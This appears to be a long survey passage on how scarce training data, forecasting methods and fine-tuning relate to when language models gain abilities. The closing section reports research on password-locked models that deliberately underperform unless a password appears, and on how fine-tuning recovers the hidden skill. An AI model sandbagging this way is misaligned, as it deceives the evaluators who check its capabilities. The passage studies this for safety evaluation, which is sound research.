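Chan and colleagues then looked for the three phases in OLMo 2 models, which had trained on ordinary text without added comparisons. As the first section described, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas, while those with 13 and 32 billion did. All four went through the early phases in the same order, but the two smaller models stayed in the position phase.

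The largest model showed much the same order on other comparisons, such as which of two people was born later or which film earned more. The researchers tested nine comparisons, each in both directions (the larger and the smaller country, for example). After 9 billion tokens, familiarity had the strongest influence in 15 of the 18 cases. It was also the strongest influence in eight of the nine cases that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where choosing the familiar name is usually wrong. The early phase is therefore hard to interpret as partial knowledge of the task. Even the 32-billion-parameter model didn't master every comparison.

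Taken alone, the OLMo 2 results fit the scale view as well as the scarce-data view, because only the bigger models learned the task. The small-model experiment favours the scarce-data view, because a model with 163 million parameters learned a comparison that one with 7 billion did not, and the obvious difference was the practice sentences added to the smaller model's training data. Those sentences were much cleaner than anything in ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't prove that a shortage of comparisons held back the 7-billion-parameter model.

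Accuracy alone can also badly mislead a forecaster. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 65% at its first saved copy and again at the end of the main training stage, nearly 4 trillion tokens later. An examiner might have taken the early score as a sign of growing skill, when the model was mostly using shortcuts. In the largest model, accuracy improved clearly but much more gradually than the word "threshold" suggests, from 56% after 9 billion tokens to 73% after 400 billion and about 85% by the end.

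### Arithmetic, ciphers and translation

Earlier researchers had found signs of the same dependence on frequency in other skills. Razeghi and colleagues reported in 2022 that models' numerical reasoning tracks how often the relevant terms occur in the training text. This suggests that the models rely on shortcuts, since a general method for multiplying numbers should work about as well on rare numbers as on common ones. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2025), which Chan and colleagues cite, also points to shortcuts. Its subtitle describes models as solving maths with "a bag of heuristics".

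Shift ciphers give a cleaner comparison because the procedure is the same for every shift. Each letter is replaced with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) used these ciphers to argue that language models do better on tasks that are common in their training text. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found the same effect in later models. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common in writing about ciphers, and worse with others. The paper's method, which has a model work out general instructions for the task and put them in the prompt, helped most on the uncommon shifts. The models evidently had some of the skill already and could apply it more widely with guidance.

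Writing out the steps can also help. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded a message with a shift of 6 when it listed every letter change, but failed to encode one when it went straight to the answer. With a shift of 3, it explained the method correctly but still decoded "udnler coptzh" as "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", replacing the first word with a real word that looks similar. So how often the answer appears in the training data can matter, as well as how often the task does.

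Translation is the best-studied case. Briakou and colleagues reported in 2023 that bilingual text scattered by accident through mostly English training data contributes to models' ability to translate. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) extended this to individual words. Models trained without deliberately added translations more often translated words correctly when those words happened to appear with a translation in their training text.

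Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested the claim by removal. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English plus French, German or Spanish, with and without the documents that mixed two languages. Such documents made up about 2% of the text. The researchers measured translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation:

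| Training text | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| Only translated documents put back | 20.2 |
| Only documents that switch between languages put back | 12.4 |

Documents that gave the same content in both languages, such as theses with two abstracts, made up 14% of the mixed-language documents, or about 0.3% of all the text. Putting them back into the training data restored most of the lost translation ability. Documents that switched between languages without repeating the content were five times as common but restored much less. The total amount of bilingual text would therefore have been a poor predictor of how well these models translated.

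The models trained without mixed documents could still translate roughly. They usually kept the main point but lost details, for example by translating "kids" as the German word for "family". The filter may have missed some bilingual text. If it didn't, models can learn part of the skill from each language separately.

The timing of translated text matters as well as the amount. When *Just Go Parallel* put all the translated text at the start of training, the models completely lost the ability to translate once that text ran out. This fits Huang and colleagues' account, in which ordinary text overwrites rare skills. Developers can also use translated text more effectively. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on documents joined to their translations and then on ordinary text beat models given only ordinary pretraining with the same budget,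 both on translation and on general language understanding.

### Variety as well as frequency

The number of examples is only part of what the data contributes. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied when a model learns a pattern independently of the particular words. They trained small models on two kinds of sequence, both made of arbitrary tokens. With words in place of the tokens, a sequence of the first kind might be "cat dog dog", followed by two new words, "sun moon". The model had to continue with "moon", because the example repeats its second word. In the second kind, the example repeated its first word.

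A model could get the right answers without a general representation of first and second items. To test for such a representation, Li and Webb altered the model's internal state at the third word, replacing the average signal for one pattern with the average signal for the other. If the model then gave the answer the other pattern required, it was using an abstract representation of the pattern. They call the share of such cases the flip rate.

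The flip rate was near zero in models that trained on 200 different sequences and reached 100% with 100,000. In more revealing runs, every model trained on two million sequences and only the vocabulary size changed. Models with 100 different tokens learned the task but had a flip rate of just 5%, while the rate was close to 100% with 500 or more. Adding patterns had a similar effect. With 100 tokens, going from two patterns to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%.

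These training sets were equally large, so the number of different sequences can't explain the gap. The amount of training is harder to rule out, because Li and Webb measured each flip rate when the model first reached 95% accuracy, and some models may have needed more training than others to get there. Much longer training raised the flip rate even with small vocabularies, so it can partly make up for a lack of variety. Li and Webb suggest that variety helps because it makes shortcuts based on particular words less useful. The architecture mattered little, and even a simple network without attention reached 100%. The models had fewer than 100 million parameters and trained only on these puzzles, so it is unclear how much variety a similar skill would need in ordinary pretraining.

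### Why facts improve smoothly when controlled mixtures show jumps

The studies of real models and the controlled experiments seem to disagree. Kandpal, Li and their colleagues found that factual accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, but in the biography experiments by Gu and colleagues, it stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Averaging could explain both, as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues, where many small jumps add up to a smooth curve. Gu and colleagues gave all their invented people the same frequency in most runs, so a growing model reached the threshold for all of them at about the same size. Real facts vary enormously in frequency. Suppose that a test's facts are spread evenly over W factors of ten in frequency, and that the critical frequency falls as 1/N^g, where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters then bring a further g factors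 of ten within reach, so the score rises by

g / W for each tenfold increase in N

which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, g = 1.152, Li's slope of 0.159 would require the facts to span about seven factors of ten. That is a wide range but a believable one for a test whose hardest questions include the work of researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

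Li offers the same explanation and some evidence for it. Scores on questions at each level of obscurity follow an S-shaped curve centred on a different model size, and the average of the seven curves is nearly straight. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Li assigned each question to a level according to which of six reference models could answer it, so the levels would almost certainly become answerable one after another. Even the steepest curve rose by only 30 points for a tenfold increase in model size, which is too gradual to call a jump.

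The results for a single BLOOM model also don't fit a simple threshold well. Accuracy climbed gradually as the document count rose from 10 to 10,000, but it should have jumped at, say, 500 if every fact needed that many documents. However, 40% of the counted documents were irrelevant, which would blur any threshold. Facts with the same count may also differ in difficulty. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that models process rare names as long strings of fragments, which weakens learning. Smith and colleagues also found partial successes, with models of every size producing some references that named real papers but gave a wrong year or author. A reference contains several facts, though, and each might still have its own threshold.

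Averaging is the most plausible reconciliation, but so far the sharp thresholds come mainly from invented facts and artificial tasks.

### Abilities that reach beyond the training data

The strongest objection to the scarce-data view is that models can succeed on cases their training text never contained. Chan and colleagues withheld a fifth of all country pairs, 4,644 in total, from the added sentences. After training with 1% task data, the model relied on the countries' areas about as much for these pairs as for the ones it had trained on. Li and Webb trained models on sequences in which each token only ever played one of the two roles, then swapped the roles in the test. Models with a large vocabulary did well even though the swapped cases had never appeared in training, while those with a small vocabulary failed.

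In a more natural example from Shao and colleagues, removing the mixed-language documents severely damaged translation but lowered scores on questions that crossed between languages by only about 10% on average. Results on tests of understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. Someone who predicted a general collapse across languages from the number of bilingual documents would have been wrong about most of these tests.

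A defender of the scarce-data view can reply that the procedure was common even where the particular case was absent, because every comparison of two countries gives practice in comparing any other two. This is a reasonable answer for the country pairs, since each country still appeared in other comparisons. But it makes the view much harder to test, because researchers would have to count how often the training text uses a procedure.

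No study discussed here has managed to count how often a general skill appears in training data. Even for facts, which can be found by searching for two names, the method of Kandpal and colleagues was right only about 60% of the time. Chan and colleagues counted mentions of countries in the OLMo 2 training text, but not passages that compare them. They describe their added sentences as a stand-in for whatever practice larger models get from ordinary text. Shao and colleagues came closest, because a document in two languages can be recognized from its text, but they still needed language-detection software to find candidates and a 70-billion-parameter model to sort them.

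Without an independent count of how often a skill appears in the data, the explanation can become circular. Researchers may say that small models lack a skill because it is rare, then treat that lack as evidence that it is rare. They can avoid this by removing a kind of text and retraining, as Shao and colleagues did, but only if they can recognise the text. It is hard to imagine a filter that would find every passage that teaches how to plan an experiment, for example.

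Forecasters can estimate how rare a fact is in training data more easily than how rare a skill is, even when a developer keeps the data secret. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in five public text collections. Ordering the questions by this count gave almost the same ranking in each collection, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Forecasters can therefore use an open corpus to estimate roughly which facts are rare in a closed one.

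## Whether fine-tuning small models predicts when larger ones will gain an ability

Nobody can yet count how often a skill appears in training text, but a forecaster can fine-tune existing models on the skill and test them. If a little fine-tuning lets a weak model succeed, a somewhat stronger one may soon succeed without any. Researchers have turned this idea into a formula that uses models still scoring at chance to predict the point at which a skill will emerge.

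### Forecasting from chance-level scores

When every model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend, but extrapolation can work very well once several models score above chance. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on a coding test from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*.

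Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this harder case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They used the 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models. Each had trained on about a trillion tokens, and the developers had published copies saved during training. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K (math word problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With few-shot prompting, the smallest model stayed at or very near chance on all four tests, while the larger two scored above chance by the end of training. The researchers could therefore forecast from the smallest model and check their forecasts against the larger ones.

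Like Du and colleagues, they measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss. Models of different sizes with the same loss got similar scores before and after fine-tuning. This meant they could use copies saved during a single training run instead of training separate models of increasing ability, which took much less compute.

### The bent line and the emergence law

Snell and colleagues describe scores on a test with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

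Perf = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Perf is the score and L is the model's pretraining loss. E is the emergence point, the loss at which the line bends. B is the score before the bend, which is 25% on MMLU, and A is how many points a model gains for each nat its loss falls below E. The straight slope is a simplification, but the aim is to locate the bend, not to predict scores far beyond it.

Fine-tuning on a test's own kind of question moved the bend to a higher loss, so weaker models could now do the task. More fine-tuning data moved it further, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU. The researchers fine-tuned the saved copies on random subsets of the task data and described the movement with what they call an emergence law:

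E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The constants k and α set how quickly the bend moves as D grows. C is the emergence point with a single example, since the logarithm of one is zero.

They put E(D) in place of E in the first formula and fitted A, B, k, α and C together to all the fine-tuned scores. Small subsets counted for more in the fit, because they come closest to the situation being forecast. An optional extra term allowed for trivial things that fine-tuning teaches, such as which answers are common. (Always giving the most frequent training answer scores 2.6% on GSM8K.)

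To get the forecast, they set D to the number of solved examples in the few-shot prompt, which is five for MMLU. This treats reading five examples as equivalent to training on five, which is doubtful in principle. However, forecasts changed little when they set D to one or to a few times the number in the prompt. Extrapolating down to five examples is a bigger leap, because the smallest fine-tuning sets often had a few hundred.

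### A worked example

Suppose that a developer has five saved copies of a small model and tests them on four-option questions. All the scores in this table are invented:

| Pretraining loss of the copy (nats) | No fine-tuning | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.70 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2.50 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| 2.30 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 37% |
| 2.10 | 25% | 25% | 31% | 45% |
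| 1.95 | 25% | 27% | 37% | 51% |

After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the score rises by 6 points as loss falls from 2.10 to 1.95, so the slope A is 40 points per nat. At a loss of 2.10, the score is 31%, which is 6 points above chance, so the bend is 0.15 nats higher, at 2.25. With the same slope, the bend is at 2.00 for 100 examples and 2.60 for 10,000.

Using logarithms to base 10 (the choice of base only changes k), log D is 2, 3 and 4 for the three dataset sizes. The bend moves by 0.25 nats between the first two sizes and by 0.35 between the last two. With α = 2, the squares of 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 9 and 16, which are 5 and 7 apart. That matches the ratio of 0.25 to 0.35, so k is 0.05 and C is 1.80. For a prompt with five examples, log D is about 0.70, and

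E(5) = 0.05 × 0.70² + 1.80 ≈ 1.82 nats

The best copy has a loss of 1.95, so a model would need a loss about 0.13 nats lower to do the task from a prompt. We can roughly estimate the compute this would take from Snell and colleagues, who give losses of 1.675 nats for Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 1.575 for the 34-billion-parameter one. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the drop of 0.1 nats took about 2.6 times the compute. At that rate, the developer's next model would need about 3.3 times the compute of the best copy.

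The answer is sensitive to small errors. The bend for 100 examples depends on one copy scoring two points above chance. If noise had put that bend at 2.02 instead of 2.00, the same calculation would give an emergence point of 1.88, and the estimated extra compute needed would fall from 3.3 times to about twice. Real fits use more copies and more dataset sizes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

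### How accurate the forecasts were

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the emergence point measured with all three model sizes. With all the data from the smallest model, they succeeded on every test:

| Test | Predicted emergence point (nats) | Actual emergence point (nats) | 90% interval for the prediction | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
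|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times |

This is impressive for models that had shown almost no ability. But the tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous, since it corresponds to about 2.6 times the compute at the Llama 2 rate. The forecast jump was slightly too early on MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, but too late on CoLA, which is the more worrying mistake for anyone using a forecast as a warning.

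The stated uncertainty was also too small. On MMLU and CoLA, the actual emergence point fell outside the 90% interval. Intervals calculated instead by refitting the law to random resamples of the data missed the emergence point on the same two tests.

The last column of the table shows how far ahead the method worked. The researchers repeated each forecast without the most advanced copy of the small model, then without the last two, three and four. Each figure in the column is the compute of the earliest copy past the emergence point, divided by the compute of the most advanced copy used in the earliest successful forecast. On MMLU, the forecast still worked without the last two copies, but discarding a third raised the error to 0.66 nats. On CommonsenseQA, discarding only the last copy raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats.

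For the GSM8K figure of 3.9 times, the researchers counted a success that came after a failure. Forecasts succeeded with two copies removed, failed with three and succeeded again with four. The failure was narrow (0.11 nats), so they may be right to attribute it to noise. Someone who stopped at the first failure would have had a warning of only about 1.3 times the compute.

Other errors were much larger, and the fitted intervals barely reflected them. With three copies removed, the CoLA forecast was wrong by 2.2 nats, with a 90% interval for the error of 2.0 to 2.4. The error also depended on which examples were used for fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues drew two random subsets of each size, and when they used only one subset per size on CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.035 nats with one draw and 1.557 with the other.

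They also compared alternative versions of the formula on the same four tests and found, for example, that replacing log D with plain D made the forecasts worse. That is a sensible check, but it means they chose the formula partly by its success on the tests used to judge it. To find out how well it works, they need to fix the formula in advance and try it on new tests.

### A forecast for harder programming problems

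Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the outcome, on a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored 0.04% on APPS, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.16%. Fine-tuning the models on subsets of its training problems shifted the bend as it had on the easier tests.

Under the fitted law, the ability would emerge at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model. Using a scaling law fitted to four Llama 2 models, the researchers predicted that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Intervals from resampling were wider, at 225 to 830 billion. Training a 325-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take 4.6 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model.

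They could not check the prediction, because it applies only to a larger model trained on the same data. They note that Meta had reportedly not optimised that data for code. A developer who wanted a model to solve APPS problems would probably add more programs to the training data before training a model almost five times larger.

### From compute to months of warning

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a forecast that works F times the compute ahead gives

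12 × ln F / ln g months of warning

If compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5), a fourfold lead in compute gives about 10 months of warning. The best results from Snell and colleagues correspond to 11 months of warning on MMLU, 10 on GSM8K, 6 on CoLA and 5 on CommonsenseQA. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is four- to sixfold a year, which would put the warning from a fourfold lead between 9 and 12 months.

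In practice, the useful warning would be shorter. The warning period starts when the existing model is ready, and the forecaster has to spend part of it collecting task data and fine-tuning. For MMLU, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned each of six copies on 13 datasets, which took 78 runs, not counting the search for good training settings. The next model may also already be in training. Better algorithms and cleaner data can let a developer reach a given loss with less compute, so the ability could appear before compute has grown fourfold.

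Growth in compute might slow, however. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has increased by about 1.4 times a year and will reach an economic limit of around nine months in about 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not make up for it with more chips, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. A fourfold lead would then amount to 13 months, still only a few months longer than the longest training runs.

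### Extensions and rival methods

The most direct extension is *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, which applies the emergence law to SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion raised success rates from 5% to as much as 44%. The law fitted the results closely, with an R² of 0.95 for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen, but these figures measure only its fit to small fine-tuned models. Testing the forecast would require comparing it with larger models that gained the ability without such fine-tuning.

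The strongest alternative to fine-tuning varies the amount of help a model gets during the test instead of its training. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of help. The first put the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt, and the second put in the whole solution with some words hidden. In the third, a stronger model that had the solution influenced the choice of each token. Scores rose smoothly with more help, even in models that could hardly solve any of the problems alone.

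They described the results with one formula, here in simplified notation:

score = max(floor, low + (high − low) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the model's compute and H is the amount of help. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the other quantities are constants fitted to the scores. Because compute and help are added together inside σ, results from a small model with a lot of help can inform predictions about a large model with none. To make a forecast, the researchers set H to zero and C to the future model's compute.

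Their main test used GSM8K scores from Delphi, a series of open models trained on one data recipe. They fitted the formula, with help from the stronger model, to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. It predicted the 25.9% score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

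A thousandfold lead would amount to more than four years at current growth, but no developer is likely to keep the same data recipe for that long. The result also depended on repeated training runs. The average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points with several random seeds for most compute budgets, but 10.2 points with only the original seed at each budget. This supports the view that random variation between runs can make a forecast from single small models unreliable.

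The versions that only reveal parts of a solution are easier to use, since they do not need a second model. The researchers averaged the forecasts from the two versions and tested the result on Delphi and on four other pairings of a model family and a test. In 17 of 19 cases, the average was closer to the largest model's score than an ordinary scaling law was. They excluded pairings in which every model scored zero from this comparison, because they considered prediction trivial there. But those pairings could show whether the method predicts jumps that never happen, and people will soon ignore warnings from a method that does.

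In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution, rather than having the model solve the problem itself. The measure can give more weight to rare words and to points where the model is uncertain. When they extrapolated from early in a training run to models with 18 times the compute, their forecasts of accuracy had about half the error of the alternatives.

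The new metrics may be most useful for problems with long solutions. A worked solution contains hundreds of small decisions, and even a weak model can get some of them right. An MMLU answer is a single letter, which may be why MMLU scores bend sharply even on a continuous metric. Snell and colleagues saw such a bend on CommonsenseQA too.

Other methods are more accurate where scores are already rising. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores on twelve benchmarks directly from compute, with an average error of 2 points for models using up to 6.7 times the compute of those they had fitted. They used only models at least 5 points above chance, so their formula cannot help predict an ability that has not begun to appear. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's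 average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. An average over so many tasks can hide large errors on the few where scores jump.

Jumps and other irregular patterns are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also change with the experimental setup. For example, CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, where the questions had more answer choices.

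Warning signs may also be detectable inside a model while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds and predicted when each would form induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Induction heads depend on another attention head, which tracks the previous token and forms first. The time when that earlier head appeared predicted the jump, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. Howe fixed the rule before testing it in two new settings, where its intervals covered 19 of 20 jumps.

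Howe also trained models that could not gain the ability. When the training text contained no repeated sequences, the early head never appeared and there were no false alarms. In a different artificial language, where tracking the previous token was useful for another reason, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn to copy. Combining the rule with a second signal removed the false alarms. So the method works only if researchers know what has to develop first and what else might cause it, and nobody knows this for an ability such as planning a cyberattack.

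### Using the method for dangerous capabilities

Snell and colleagues hoped that their method would eventually give warning of dangerous abilities, but they tested it only on ordinary benchmarks. Applying it to dangerous abilities would be difficult because fine-tuning requires at least hundreds of solved examples. For a task such as making a pathogen more dangerous, both the dataset and the fine-tuned models would be hazardous. For long tasks that combine many skills, such as breaking into a company's network, experts would have to record complete solutions, which is slow and expensive. Snell and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning may be less effective on these long tasks.

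Giving a model hints, or measuring how well it predicts an expert's solution, requires solutions only to the test problems and does not create a more dangerous model. These methods are therefore easier to justify, though the solutions may still be too sensitive to write down. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest giving a hint for a long task by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. They have not tried this or used hints in any safety test.

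*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to avoid new hazardous data. Researchers would take existing experiments on how much older models help people do harm and fit a weighted sum of public benchmark scores to the results. They could then use the same weights to quickly estimate how much each new model would help. This might work well for steady improvement. It may be less reliable for a dangerous skill that jumps because the relevant training data is scarce. Public benchmarks may not require what that data teaches, so scores could rise without indicating that a jump is near.

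The emergence law may also fail when training data is scarce. If something the task requires appears in the training data less often than the small models' critical frequency, fine-tuning on a few hundred examples might leave all of them at chance, with no bend to measure. A larger fine-tuning dataset might produce a bend by teaching the missing facts directly, but this would show how much teaching the small models needed, not the size at which a model starts to learn those facts from ordinary text. The law should therefore work best where small models lack a format or the final step of a skill, and worst where they lack thousands of separate facts. Earlier experiments suggest that unfamiliarity with the task held down scores on MMLU and GSM8K, the tests on which the law predicted emergence furthest ahead.

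It is also unclear how often the method gives false alarms, because Snell and colleagues chose four tests on which larger models had already succeeded. The emergence law always produces a value for E, and nobody has shown that this value would be suitably distant for an ability that larger models fail to gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes forecasting of safety-relevant jumps as "underdeveloped" and says that nearly all evidence for early warnings from inside models comes from looking back at completed training runs.

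The assumption of a fixed data mix is probably the most serious weakness at the frontier. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, likewise rely on loss as a guide to ability only while the pretraining data stays the same. Snell and colleagues found that two versions of OpenLLaMA rose above chance on MMLU at different losses. The second version had a different mix of web text and code, as well as a new tokenizer. They measured the loss of both on the same outside collection of web pages, and the threshold was 2.318 nats for the new version and 2.226 for the old one.

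That difference of 0.09 nats is almost as large as the error they allowed in a successful forecast. A forecaster who had relied on the old models would have expected the jump to come later than it did. Fine-tuning the small model from the new version gave a prediction of 2.311 nats, very close to the actual value. The method can therefore work on a new mix if someone first trains a small model on it. A developer can do this before a large run, but outside forecasters usually can't because they don't know what the next model will train on.

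Even a correct forecast gives only the point at which a model first does better than chance when prompted. That may be well before the model is competent enough to be dangerous, or well after someone could fine-tune a weaker model to do the task. In the worked example, the best copy scores 25% from a prompt but 37% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. For a model whose parameters anyone can download, the emergence point that matters is E(D) for the largest dataset an attacker could obtain. Researchers can measure that directly on existing models, without extrapolating down to five examples.

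## How little training brings out an ability that a model already holds

When a model fails a test, fine-tuning can either elicit an ability that the model holds but does not show, or teach it an ability that it lacks. Someone with a handful of examples and little money may be able to elicit an ability. Teaching one takes more data, and its cost is easier to estimate in advance. How much an attacker would have to spend to get a dangerous ability out of a weak model therefore depends largely on whether the model already holds it.

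### Why a higher score does not show which one happened

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. Under the paper's definition, a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well, even if nobody has found that prompt yet. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply much of the ability.

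Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether a model already had an ability, because two models can improve by the same amount for different reasons. Suppose two models score 25% on a four-option test, and both score 80% after training on the same 1,000 questions. The first already knew the subject and only had to learn to answer with a letter, while the second learned the subject from the questions.

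To tell such cases apart, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look at how quickly the loss falls during training. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L_test) + (ℓ₂ − L_test) + … + (ℓₙ − L_test)

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training answer just before it trains on that answer, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The unit is the bit, which is about 0.69 nats. A model that gives each of four options a 25% chance has a loss of 2 bits.

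Suppose both models in the example finish with a loss of 0.5 bits. The first has a loss of 2 bits on its first 10 training questions and 0.5 bits after that, so its EDL is 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. The second stays at 2 bits for 600 questions before dropping to 0.5, so its EDL is 600 × 1.5 = 900 bits. The second model had to take in sixty times as much usable information to reach the same score. Subtracting the loss on new questions keeps memorisation out of the total. If the training answers are random, a model can memorise them all and its EDL will still be close to zero.

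Elicitation can work with very little training because an example may only have to show the model which of its abilities to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one solved example shows which kind of answer the examiner wants.

In experiments with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, Donoway and colleagues report that EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew when training elicited an existing ability, but rose at first when training taught a new one. In their most convincing result, a model that had already been taught multiplication in ordinary notation needed only about a tenth to a hundredth as much information for a related task. *Bits That Count*, which applies the same measure to tasks from arithmetic to science questions, reports that a few bits from a single example could often bring out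 a large part of a model's maximum performance.

EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons have to hold the method fixed. Learning a format also produces an early burst of EDL unrelated to the underlying ability, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself. That helps less on a test like MMLU, where the answer is a letter and the model has to learn both the format and the content through the same token.

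Another approach limits how many parameters the training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes, far too little to store a large body of facts. But finding the right values for those parameters may still take many examples, so the small parameter count is weak evidence about how large a dataset an attacker would need.

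The boundary may also be less sharp than the two words suggest. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) looks for the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to a target score. A program of a few kilobytes could be enough for strong results in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. However, high performance with only pretraining often took megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut the length needed to less than a kilobyte. A pretrained model can apparently hold an ability in a form that still takes a long program to reach.

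### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

A clean test of elicitation needs models that are known to have an ability they don't show. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The researchers then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weak model they imitated on coding and mathematics had 1 billion.

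On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving competition mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, where each answer is one of four letters, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full solution contains more information than an answer letter, which fits the bit-counting above, since the letter carries at most 2 bits.

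These figures are probably too optimistic for the old models that failed MMLU. The password-locked model got plenty of practice with correct MMLU answers during the locking. The Pythia models had almost none before Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave them 64,000 practice questions.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, outperformed it but stayed well short of their hidden performance, however many examples they trained on. This is a problem for developers who test for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning on an older model's answers. On code critiques, which explain what is wrong with a program, even good demonstrations left the models far below their hidden performance, probably because the models could not imitate them well.

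The training also restored hidden abilities that the demonstrations did not cover. Greenblatt and colleagues used 512 demonstrations from one part of a task, such as one area of mathematics, and tested the model on the other parts. Performance usually recovered about as much as it did with demonstrations from the whole task, though results on MMLU varied by subject. Training on code could restore mathematical ability, and vice versa. This also happened when each area had its own password, although the abilities in those models were less thoroughly hidden before training. Demonstrations from outside the hidden areas worked much less well.

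Results were weaker when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In one version, the model produced 640 solutions per round for 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and critiques. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, so it hardly ever produced a solution worth rewarding. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model produced random tokens instead.

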